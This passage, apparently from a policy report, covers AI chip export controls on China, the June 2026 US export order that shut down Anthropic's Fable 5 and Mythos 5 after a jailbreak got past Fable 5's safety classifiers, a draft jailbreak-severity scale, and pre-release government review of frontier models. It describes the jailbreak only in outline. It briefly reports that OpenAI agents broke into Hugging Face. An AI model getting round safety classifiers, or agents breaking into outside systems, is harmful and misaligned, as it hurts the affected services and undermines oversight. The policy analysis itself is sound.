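Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the quarter before, but Nvidia's total revenue from data-centre processors fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, which was still 50% more than a year earlier. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to customers outside China. Other buyers were making up for most of the loss, which is a reason to doubt that the controls cut into Nvidia's research budget during the boom. The missing Chinese sales would hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere slumped.

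Some sales were never lost, because Nvidia was still paid for the H100s that were smuggled and for the chips that ByteDance rents in Johor. However, the United States lost control over where those chips went.

The cost to third countries is harder to quantify. The Framework, which would have imposed the heaviest limits on them, never took effect. Egan reports that even close allies had begun to call for AI computing from outside the United States, which is a sign of distrust but does not show lost output. Malaysia may have gained on balance, since Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them there.

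### Chinese substitutes

Export controls can encourage the restricted country to build its own industry, as India did with its Param computers. Chinese chip makers have grown. ChinaTalk estimates that they have supplied 904,000 H100-equivalents, half of the computing power inside China, and that Huawei made more than three quarters of that. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold more than 150,000 chips. However, CNAS notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made some of Huawei's chips, which makes them a weak example of substitution. American officials were investigating whether that broke the export rules.

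China is still far from self-sufficient despite growth in domestic production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia by then to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of 99 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The December 2024 limits on memory may therefore matter more than the limits on processors.

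Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's largest known AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee.

Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. This may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular finished models and have begun to power some training. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip makers had largely overcome the American limits, but he was promoting his own product.

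It is unclear how much of this growth the controls caused. China had been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2022, and its main investment fund has invested close to $100 billion. The controls gave Chinese developers a reason to accept worse chips, while the limits on memory and equipment made better ones harder to produce.

### The case that the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that American buyers have received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and that China cannot make up the difference at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei raised production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. Those H200s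 would provide slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies have now.

Those subject to the controls behave as if the limits restrict them. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could get the chips legally.

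Critics reply that the seven-to-one ratio doesn't measure the effect of the controls. American technology companies were spending far more on data centres anyway, and in late 2025 and 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep H20s and H200s out of China. The price evidence is also mixed. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which would be surprising if they were scarce there. Most importantly, the extra computing power has given American developers a lead of only months. Supporters answer that this lag compares only the best single models. More chips also let a country run more copies of a model, serve more customers and try more experiments, which test scores don't measure. This answer is sound for economic and military use, but it is much weaker if the worry is a single dangerous model, which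 a small group could run on a few chips.

### The case that they failed

The opposing argument is that American companies gave up sales for controls that determined buyers got around. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Chinese developers have kept within four to eight months of the best American models, and their models' lag in hacking skills was shorter in mid-2026 than in 2025. Chinese chip makers also gained customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

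Much of this is evidence against how the controls were drafted and enforced, more than against the idea of limiting chips. By CNAS's figures, BIS had $55 million a year for export enforcement, while the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit. Officials also did not restrict rented chips for years. Even with all the leaks, China has about a seventh of the world's AI computing power.

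The smuggled chips are also less useful than their number suggests, because Nvidia will not service smuggled clusters and buyers often get chips in small lots, which are harder to combine into one large machine. A government can cut off a rented chip if it can find out who is using it, but Washington knew less about rentals than about any other part of the problem because it had never required cloud companies to report their Chinese customers.

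## The export order against two Anthropic models, June 2026

Until 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use their models. In April of that year Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model's abilities too dangerous for general release. The model could find unknown software flaws, some of them in open-source code that experts had studied for decades, and link several flaws into a complete attack without help.

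Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, a form of differential access in which organisations it chose used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). After consulting American security agencies, Anthropic added about 40 more American software companies.

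Foreign governments and companies also wanted the model to repair their own code. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The approval was informal because BIS had long advised that using software on somebody else's servers was not an export. Herrera and Nolan don't say which governments asked for access or which received it.

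Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more organisations. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Other press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the additions had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the company released its next models.

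### June 9 to June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, that gets only slightly past the classifiers will therefore usually produce something harmless. Anthropic was more worried about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

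Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the launch.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite the classifiers. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of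 the danger to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading companies' models.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreigners from both models. Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga* reproduces a reporter's account that Amodei then told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

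### What the letter said

Bloomberg obtained the letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement would last until further notice, and breaking it would carry criminal and civil penalties.

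Lawyers writing before the text was public had to guess which law Lutnick had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* pointed to the department's power over exports that might help make weapons of mass destruction. The letter instead cites section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control act, as codified, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cites section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

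A notice of this kind, called an "is informed" letter, is private, takes effect at once and needs no public comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies in this way.

Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. In the letter, Lutnick named a legal category of risk but gave no facts, such as what military-intelligence work the models would help with. This explains why reports disagreed on whether he had given a reason. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

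Under the deemed export rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States is legally treated as having exported it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Whether a company needs an export licence normally depends on the country, so it may be free to show a British engineer something that it needs a licence to show an Iranian one. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination, so showing either engineer would need one. The order shut out a French researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's offices, but not a French colleague with a green card. An online service can usually tell roughly where a customer is, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions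 of users.

The order also depended on treating use of a model as a "release" of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release of it. The essay argues that access shouldn't count as a release even if customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. It draws an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the rule on deemed exports leaves out even though engineers can laboriously recover the source code from it.

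The House seemed to share the doubt. In January 2026 it had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered model weights the clearest case of controlled technology, though a control on them would affect only foreign staff at Anthropic, since customers never receive the weights. The department had a category for weights, 4E091, but had stopped enforcing the Framework that created it. He also thought that certain answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. That theory would support a control on dangerous answers, but the letter controlled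 the models themselves, including their harmless answers.

Unlike the chip limits, the letter set no capability threshold. It named two models from one company, so other developers could not tell from it whether their own models were too capable to sell abroad.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government never published a technical finding. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still advised the administration, gave its side publicly, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done the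 analysis itself, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It didn't think this justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It added that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak.

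Anthropic later tested this claim and reported that its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried also matched Fable 5 on the single piece of attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had its best models offline. But the tests are specific enough for anyone with access to the Amazon report to check, and the government published nothing against them. They compare only what the jailbreak had produced so far, and officials could reasonably fear what else it might produce, since Fable 5 had the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of that ability. A narrow jailbreak isn't proof that a broader one exists, and the government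 offered no evidence that anybody had found one.

Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. By Sunday, June 14, more than 80 of them, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. One reason was that defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost access to it on the same evening as everyone else.

### Eighteen days

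Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, joined by the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to press accounts, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with present methods. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Amodei and Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in France on Wednesday, and by Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal that included a joint method for judging how serious a jailbreak was.

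On June 18 two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and notice procedure in the section of the act it cited. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and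 argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so the weaker product was unavailable everywhere while the stronger one was back in use. This makes sense if officials trusted the chosen customers more than they trusted the classifiers.

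On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models by letter. The letter lists Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

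Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company says it will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will tell officials about significant jailbreaks. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users were complaining within days that it performed worse. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier made Fable 5 more frustrating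 for programmers and hardly any safer.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had shown that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level.

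| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up greatly |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
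| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain differs from the other criteria because if a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessors stop and record CJS-0, however easy, broad or well known the technique is. They measure the gain against whatever is available on the day of the assessment, including weaker AI models. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

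Capability gain therefore sets a minimum relative to what is already available. The Framework's control on weights had a similar minimum, which exempted closed models no stronger than the best open-weight model. Anthropic uses the same baseline to decide what Fable 5 may do. Its classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and they treat searches for flaws that those models can find as low-risk.

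Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would rate CJS-0, since other models had reproduced everything in the report. Anthropic had thus proposed a standard under which it would have won the argument in June. The standard is nonetheless reasonable for deciding whether to withdraw a single product, because withdrawing Fable 5 does not hinder an attacker who can get the same answer from another model, while everyone else loses a good deal.

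Like the marginal-risk test for open weights, the standard can miss danger that builds up over a series of releases. If one company makes a dangerous capability available, other companies' jailbreaks that expose the same capability count as adding no risk. The baseline includes open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and hosted models such as GPT-5.5, which their developers could still restrict.

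To guard against scores that are too low, Anthropic lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity level above the calculated one, but not lower it. They may do so, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix is possible. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. These rules do not bind the government, which could again act on a jailbreak that scores zero.

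### Allies, customers and lawyers

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026) complained that a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo now counted as equally dangerous. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, and critics abroad called for technology that the US government could not switch off.

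Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejected the idea of a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he allows that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but sees no deliberate move against allies. He seems right about the intention, since the order cut off Americans too. But whatever the intention, a European bank lost the model, and its government had no part in the decision.

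American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back, when Lutnick relaxed the controls on June 26. On June 30, with the controls gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on access for its international Glasswing partners. Allied organisations no longer faced a legal bar, but they still depended on an informal decision in Washington, much as they had in the spring.

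Law firms told customers to prepare for another shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to such a model and find out which foreign employees could reach it through those tools. Spencer Fane pointed out that many contracts have a gap for an 18-day shutdown, which is longer than the short failures for which providers usually give credits but may be too short to justify cancelling. The firm also suggested contract terms requiring suppliers to be able to switch to another model.

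Most export lawyers who commented thought the order went beyond established law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called its legal ground "very shaky". Mayer Brown was concerned that if BIS can require a license for remote use of an AI model, it can probably do the same for other cloud products, especially security tools that find flaws. The firm suggested a more orderly approach, in which BIS would set technical parameters for models of concern and publish a control that covers all developers. That would have given the government a capability floor, which it could have used to answer the House members' question about other models.

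Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of leading models and for government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Critics of the export order also pointed to the June 2 executive order, issued ten days earlier, in which the administration chose voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

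### Was it political?

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and the company wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company. Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

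The better evidence that officials singled out Anthropic comes from reports, noted by Rozenshtein, that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, although Jassy had told Bessent that all of them worried him. Spencer Fane also notes, as a smaller sign, that Lutnick addressed the withdrawal letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, after sending the original order to Amodei.

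But officials also had reasons for concern unrelated to the Pentagon contract. After the trouble over the Glasswing list, the National Security Agency had wanted controls before Fable 5 came out, and the jailbreak report came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a reported fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, though only anonymous sources support it. Anthropic was also not the only company the government restrained, since two weeks after the order it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But it made that request before release, whereas it gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after release. Bad relations may explain that difference, but nobody has shown that they caused the order.

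At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the June 2 order.

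## Review of models before release, June to October 2026

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses the same problem through cooperation. The order invites developers to show the government their strongest models before releasing them. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

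### Executive Order 14409

Much of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is about cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government computers against attack. It also told the Treasury to form a clearing house where AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Homeland Security had to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate".

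Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to prepare the review. They had to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials therefore measure the dangerous skill directly instead of using a proxy such as training compute. A model's ability to help make biological weapons doesn't count toward the threshold.

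The director of the NSA decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already assessing models, but the department only advises on the design of the process. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its model scored without learning where the threshold is.

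The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners". Public release comes after that stage, though press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A developer that submitted a model on October 1 and used the full period would give it to the first partners, such as banks or power companies, on October 31. The order doesn't set the time between that release and the public one.

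Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order says that early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but it doesn't say who qualifies or whether a developer may choose a partner that officials oppose.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only section 3, so the Commerce Department kept its powers under the 2018 export control act, which it used against Anthropic that month. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

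In the law firm commentary *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out that the order does not penalize companies for staying out. They warn, however, that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status.

### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready before the framework existed. On June 25, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch.

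OpenAI agreed to stagger the release, and the next day it opened the three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 partners. The government had approved each partner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. It told Fortune that it had sent names and received feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI's account differs in substance from The Next Web's only if the company could have kept a partner that officials objected to.

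Sol, the strongest of the three, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical", the top level for cyber risk in its safety policy. The company added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools.

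The limit also applied to the cheaper models, Terra and Luna. This may be because OpenAI reported strong gains in hacking skill for all three models. However, a rule for covered models would normally separate the strongest from the rest. OpenAI complained that this kind of access process keeps the best tools from security teams and partners abroad, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

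Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the public got the models on July 9, two weeks after the request, following more government tests and meetings. A White House official objected to the word "permission", saying in Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

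The official was right about the order, but OpenAI received the request while a government letter had made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable everywhere, and it could reasonably fear a similar letter. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "informal" licensing without consistent rules. It is unknown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

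### A framework that companies know from memory

The administration finished the framework around the deadline and went over it with invited companies at the White House on August 4. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, the companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reports that the companies had commented on a draft, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text. The companies therefore rely largely on memory, and public knowledge of the text comes from anonymous accounts of what they remember.

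Those accounts agree that the review covers only closed models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, people briefed on the meetings say a covered model is closed-source and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms, and one source summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

The vagueness of "state-of-the-art" affects which models officials review. In the invented table at the start, Dogwood was the best at hacking and Birch the best on general ability. If the term refers to hacking, officials should examine Dogwood first. If it refers to general ability, they should examine Birch, and Dogwood could go on sale without a review. Elm is exempt either way because anyone can download its weights.

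The phrase also makes the threshold for review depend on what other models can already do. Once several companies have models with a certain hacking skill, that skill is no longer state of the art, and the next company to reach it may release its model without review.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials would review only American developers' top products. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models were exempt. The framework reportedly also states that it does not restrict open models after release.

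In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer defended the exemption for open-weight models by saying that a voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. He is right that it wouldn't work for them, since Moonshot has no reason to give the NSA a model, but this doesn't explain why American open-weight models are exempt. An American developer could submit a model before publishing it, and the case for review is stronger for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published weights. Amodei had asked for mandatory reviews of both. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

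Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports disagreement over who gains from the exemption. Some people expect open developers to catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

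During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Nolan thinks this could address a gap in many earlier proposals, which overlooked what companies do with unreleased models internally. That gap had become hard to ignore in July, when OpenAI agents, some running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

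Officials asked for versions as close to release as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model are a better guide to the product customers will get, but they leave the developer little time to change it. The framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated Critical for cyber risk. OpenAI announced the rating on September 1 and began releasing the model on September 3. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News.

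In June, only about 20 organisations could use any of the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also started Astra with selected organisations, but promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days and limited its hacking functions instead. A September Axios article, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get those functions in full. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Most customers lose little this way, and OpenAI can widen access for defenders later. But this arrangement relies on safeguards that users may get around, which was the problem with Fable 5.

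Outsiders cannot tell whether the review influenced these limits. The rating gave OpenAI its own reasons to set them. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results or disclose that it happened, so the public might not have known about Astra's review without Altman's remark.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The order makes the test classified but not the framework, which the government separately chose to keep private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explains that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

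A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that officials had little to hide. In his view, nobody can certify a model as safe, and the review's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming. That could help it with both cyberattack and cyberdefence, so it would want to keep the details private anyway.

The history of the chip limits suggests another argument for secrecy. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fall just outside published limits, which it could not have done without knowing them. A developer could likewise train a model to do badly on a published test. But this argument is much weaker for a voluntary review, since a developer can decline to take part.

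Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through its process. This is a reason to revise the criteria often, and officials could do so in public.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that firms outside the briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the process. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published.

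In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article for Tech Policy Press, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review leading models before release. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. She points out that the government has long published the bit lengths of controlled encryption and the performance of controlled hardware in its export rules, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, and keep the test questions classified. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will need a review.

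De Mooy would use a compute figure only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks for changes made after training. When the review period ended, the developer could release the model by default. Officials could restrict it for longer only by citing the law that allowed it and giving written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. Under these rules, Lutnick would have kept the powers he used in June's export order but would have had to explain the danger. She concedes that an executive order cannot compel a company to submit anything, so most of her safeguards would need either a law or officials willing to bind themselves.

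She also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. She writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. But CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so any such instruction did not cover every model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the test classified, but objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from the developers whose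 models they would test. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but they would still depend on the government for contracts. Adding an assessor would also take time, and the agencies have at most 30 days.

The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that already had access without any published criteria. Criteria based on function could help the defenders who are hardest to identify, such as volunteer software maintainers.

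### Bills and the September Accord

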